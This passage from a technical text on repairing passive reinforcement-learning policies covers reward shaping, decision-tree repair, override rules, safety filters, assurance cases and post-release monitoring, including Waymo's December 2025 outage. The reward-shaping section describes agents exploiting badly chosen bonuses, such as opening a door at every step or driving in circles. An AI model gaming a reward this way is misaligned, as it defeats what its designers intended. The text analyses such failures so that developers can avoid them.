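When a check shows that a policy waits when it should act, its developers can change the reward, retrain it on the situations where it failed, add a rule that overrides it, or have it ask a person for help. Any of these repairs can introduce a new fault.

### Changing the reward

The simplest cure for passivity is a bonus for acting, and it can easily go wrong. If the tiger agent earns a bonus each time it opens a door, whatever is behind it, the values at a discount factor of 0.95 become:

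| Bonus per door | Always listen | Open at a lead of two | Listen once, then open | Always open the left door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 19.4 | −73.6 | −900 |
| 30 | −20 | 173 | 219 | −300 |
| 100 | −20 | 532 | 901 | 1,100 |

A bonus of just over 20 makes opening a door after a single sound worth more than waiting for a lead of two. Above about 81, opening the left door at every step is worth more than either. An agent that does this exceeds any minimum number of interventions but finds the tiger half the time. A smaller bonus avoids the problem but may not help training much, because an agent that picks actions at random needs a bonus of about 44 before it does better than one that always listens.

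Penalizing missed triggers is safer. Suppose the agent loses 5 points whenever it listens while one side leads by two. The penalty can only lower a policy's value, and the policy that opens at a lead of two never incurs it, so it remains the best. Always listening becomes worse than before. The argument fails if the trigger is badly chosen and the best policy sometimes keeps listening after it.

Rewards for movement need similar care, because a vehicle rewarded for speed alone would be rewarded for driving in circles. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, reward a simulated vehicle for how much closer each step brings it to its goal. Driving back and forth gains it almost nothing, because it loses reward when it moves away from the goal.

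### Correcting individual decisions

Developers can also add the counterexamples to the training data, together with the right response to each. Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee that the policy will get them right. It may also change decisions that were already good, because a single weight in a neural network can affect many decisions.

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, avoid the first problem and reduce the second by using policies made of decision trees. Each policy starts with 20 trees. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and ends at a leaf, which holds a score for every action. The policy adds up the scores from all the trees and takes the action with the highest total. The repair works in a loop:

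1. Search for runs that end in harm.
2. Find the decision in each run after which the policy could no longer guarantee safety.
3. Change the leaf scores so that a different action wins in every faulty state found so far, keeping the sum of all the changes as small as possible.
4. Repeat until the search finds no new faults, then try to prove the policy safe. If the proof attempt finds an unsafe run, return to step 2.

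Each faulty state reaches only one leaf per tree, so step 3 changes few numbers. If two faulty states reach the same leaves but need incompatible changes, the program adds a small tree to separate them.

The benchmarks cover 13 kinds of problem, including stacking blocks, loading aircraft parts and driving on icy roads. The paper reports 21 versions of these, and the loop produced a repaired policy for 19. The share of starting states from which the policy could cause harm fell in 18 of them. In the other, no safe policy exists. A verifier proved six of the final policies safe. The policies reached their goals more often in nine cases, equally often in seven and less often in three. Some of the results were:

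| Problem | Unsafe starting states, before and after | Runs that reached the goal, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga, 5 jigs (aircraft parts) | 100% → 0% | 69.4% → 100% |
| Follow Car | 22.4% → 0% | 77.6% → 100% |
| Two-way line with ice, smaller version | 100% → 0% | 17.2% → 13.8% |
| Blocksworld CI | 1.1% → 0% | 92.0% → 77.7% |
| Blocksworld CA | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% |
| Transport | 2.3% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

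Repair often helped policies reach their goal more frequently, because a run that ends in harm can't reach it. In Blocksworld, the repaired policies were safe but went round in cycles without making progress. The Transport policy had no unsafe runs after the repair, but it never reached its goal before or after.

In Blocksworld CI, the loop had found only one fault. Overriding the decision in that state alone removed all the harm and left goal-reaching at 92.8%. Changing the leaf scores also affected other states, where the original decision was presumably better. But overriding individual states seldom fixes enough. In Follow Car, overriding 2,224 faults one at a time left 22.4% of the test states unsafe, while changing the leaf scores left none. Changing the leaf scores can therefore repair faults the loop hasn't found, but it can also damage good decisions.

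The loop corrects unsafe actions, so it will repair a wrongful wait only if the definition of harm includes missed deadlines. Cascioli and colleagues didn't test such a definition.

### Forcing a different action

A rule outside the network can interrupt a long wait. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) proposes one for Custard, a program that sets how fast a computer sends data. If the network's inputs and chosen action have stayed the same for ten rounds, the rule blocks that action once, so a controller stuck at a low rate has to take the action with the next-highest score.

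The forced action may be a bad one. Suppose a tiger agent that always listens has a value of −20, and a rule then makes it open a door after every ten listens. Its new value depends on which door it opens, even though it acts equally often either way. If it always opens the left door, its value falls to about −81. If it opens the door opposite the side where it has heard the tiger more often, and chooses at random when the counts are tied, its value rises to about −5.6.

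Katz also suggests blocking the repeated action at random, with a very low probability at each step. The block is certain to come eventually, but it may come too late. With a probability of 1% per step, the car on the railway crossing has about a 15% chance of still being there after 190 steps.

The action that replaces a blocked one also matters. DeepRM, a scheduler for a computing cluster, sometimes tries to start a job that doesn't exist. Its developers' rule changes these requests to "pass", which can leave the cluster idle. Katz's version blocks only the invalid requests and uses the network's next choice instead, which may be a real job.

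Several rules together can block every action. In one of Katz's examples, a network chooses between two actions. One rule blocks the first action whenever certain inputs appear, and another blocks the second action after three uses in a row. If those inputs persist, the rules eventually block both actions and the system stops. Katz recommends checking automatically for such deadlocks after adding each rule.

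### Asking a person

A policy that is unsure can hand the decision to a person, which works if someone answers before the deadline. Suppose a support team can answer 20 requests a minute and usually gets 15. If a storm raises the number to 60, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 20 minutes. The same event can make every copy of the policy ask for help at once, so the checker should test the policy with the delays that a widespread emergency would cause.

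### When a safety filter makes a policy passive

A *safety filter* checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that could lead to harm. A filter that blocks too much can make an active policy passive. For example, suppose the robot that has four steps to cross the trolley's path has a policy of moving right at every step. A filter that blocks only collisions stops the first move, then lets the robot cross behind the trolley and arrive with a step to spare. A stricter filter that keeps the robot out of the middle column until the trolley has left makes it wait too long to cross in time. The network still outputs a move at every step, so testing it without the filter would not reveal this passivity.

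In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that safety filters need not reduce performance, though many researchers have assumed they inevitably do. The proof applies to a perfect filter, which keeps the agent within the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. The filter leaves an action alone if the action is certain to keep the agent in that set, and otherwise substitutes one that is.

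An agent that learns to do almost as well as possible with a perfect filter in place is almost as good as the best safe policy. The filter leaves a policy that is already safe unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner. It makes any other policy safe, so no filtered policy can do better than the best safe one.

The proof has several conditions:

- The filter is perfect, so it never blocks a safe action or lets an unsafe one through.
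- Every run starts in the safe set.
- The environment's rules, the rewards and the filter don't change over time.
- Training gets close to the best policy available with the filter.
- The deployed system uses the same filter.

The theorem doesn't cover adding a filter to a finished policy unless the policy happens to be nearly optimal with that filter. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports of "chattering", in which a policy unaware of its filter keeps attempting blocked actions. If the reward makes waiting the best safe policy, training with even a perfect filter still produces a policy that waits.

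In practice, filters are approximate. Oh and colleagues tested two on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal and driving round a circle. They trained five policies for each combination. One filter uses a trained network to judge whether the present state is safe. Training with it produced some violations, but fewer than training without a filter. The other filter simulates the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allows the action if the car can still come to a safe stop. Training with this filter produced no violations on either task, and the policies performed at least as well as those trained without a filter.

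That second filter is valid because stopping is always safe for this car. At a railway crossing, the same filter could allow a stop on the tracks, so it would have to require the car to stop clear of them.

### Testing the repaired system

After any repair, the checker must retest the network, the rules, the filter and any human help together as one system. A model checker must include each rule's memory, such as the counter that tracks how often an action has repeated. A proof about the network's output must also cover what the filter does with that output.

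The logs should record both the action the network proposes and the action the system carries out. If the network proposes a timely intervention in 95% of triggered runs but the system carries one out in only 60%, the filter is probably too strict. Conversely, when the watching baseline runs through a filter that takes evasive action, the combined system may appear active even though the network only proposes waiting.

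Developers also need to keep some tests out of training. If they retrain on every counterexample, passing those cases may only show that the policy has memorized them. Where a problem had enough starting states, Cascioli and colleagues used one set of 10,000 to find faults and a different 10,000 to measure the result. The Blocksworld and Beluga problems didn't have enough, so those results come from the same states that the repair used. A policy can also pass a test because it trained on a near-copy, so a checker should put all the variants of one failure either in the training set or in the test set.

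Even a hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated attempts. The checker can keep the total risk of approving a bad policy within 5% over five rounds of repair by allowing 1% per round and using fresh runs each time. Each round then needs 90 triggered runs without a failure, instead of 59, to support a response rate of 95%.

### Putting the evidence together

Someone deciding whether to release a policy needs to know which requirement each result supports. Imrie and colleagues propose a procedure for this called AMLAS-RL, which adapts an earlier method for other kinds of machine learning. It has six stages:

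1. Define what the learned component must do for the whole system to be safe.
2. Turn this into requirements that the developers can use and test.
3. Plan the training, the developers' own tests and a separate verification.
4. Train the policy and run the developers' tests.
5. Verify the policy.
6. Test it as part of the complete system.

Each stage adds evidence to a written argument for safety, and after a failure the developers return to an earlier stage. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers can't see while they build the policy.

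The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. It starts with 250 units of energy and loses one at each step, even if it stands still. There are three requirements:

- It reaches the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

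The vehicle must reach the goal with energy left, which works as a deadline of 250 steps. A parked vehicle would never hit the obstacle, and if it started outside the unsafe zones it would also meet the limit on those zones, but it would fail to reach the goal.

The policy passed the developers' 1,000 trials, reaching the goal in 60.2% of them. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They also used 5,000 trials to estimate a Markov chain, which they analysed with the model checker PRISM. The chain tracks only energy, distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether the vehicle is travelling, inside a zone, at the goal or in a collision.

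| | 500 random trials | 250 trials near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues judge that the policy meets all three requirements in general but fails the first two near the obstacle. They recommend going back to stage 3. Judging the policy only by its collision rates would have led to its release, because every rate is below 10%.

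The evidence that the vehicle reaches the goal often enough is weaker than it looks in the table. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 60%, the vehicle would need about 319 successes in 500 trials, and it had 304. The result near the obstacle doesn't prove a failure, since a vehicle with a true rate of exactly 60% would do that badly about a quarter of the time. The average time in unsafe zones doesn't show whether individual missions exceeded the limit. If three-quarters of missions spent 5 steps there and the rest spent 47, the average would still be 15.5.

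The model checking adds less than a separate method normally would, because the chain's probabilities come from more runs of the same simulator. The printed formulas also swap two labels, so as written they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. The reported results match the intended requirements, so the error may be only in the paper. Testing the formulas on a vehicle that never moves and on one that drives straight at the obstacle can catch errors like this.

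In the 500 random trials, about a third of the missions ended with neither a collision nor an arrival, presumably because the energy ran out. Successful missions in the developers' tests took only about 89 steps on average, so the vehicle usually had time to spare when it succeeded. Imrie and colleagues don't report whether it stood still, circled or got stuck in the unfinished missions. A 60% requirement allows many such failures, and one could count the passive ones from a log of positions.

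### Monitoring after release

Once the policy is in use, the operator should log every trigger, how long the policy takes to respond, the action it proposes and the action the system carries out. As in testing, the record of triggers must not depend on the policy's own reports.

An alarm level has to catch a real decline without going off too often. Suppose there are 200 triggers a day and tests suggest that the policy misses 1% of its deadlines. An alarm set to go off at seven misses in a day will give a false alarm about once in 230 days. If the miss rate rises to 5%, the alarm has about an 88% chance of going off on the first day. A sudden drop in the number of triggers should also raise an alarm, because the policy may be avoiding them or a sensor may have failed.

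A daily count is too slow when many copies of a policy fail at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of the city, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests backed up and some cars waited in the road for answers. A test of the driving software alone could have missed the delays, because they came at least partly from a safeguard that Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller.

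The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the affected area, so some cars stopped more than once. City officials said each stop lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

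According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), Waymo said at 4 p.m. that it was still serving the city. At 5:46, the mayor texted its chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, and at 6 p.m. the company paused the service. An alarm based on the number of cars stopped at the same time might have prompted an earlier pause. Operators could, for example, decide in advance to stop new trips into the area once 20 cars have been stopped in traffic for more than two minutes.

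California has since set its own time limits. Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. They must also report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted, what they did to move the car, and whether the car blocked emergency crews or stood on railway tracks.

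These reports will miss many passive failures. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives on by itself doesn't count. If a person took over only in the 63 retrievals, about 4% of the stoppages in the power cut would have qualified. An operator's own log should therefore include every stop in traffic that lasts longer than the deadline, however it ends.

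Waymo's repair gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Information about power cuts wouldn't help a car in a flood, but an alarm that counts stopped cars can detect both problems.
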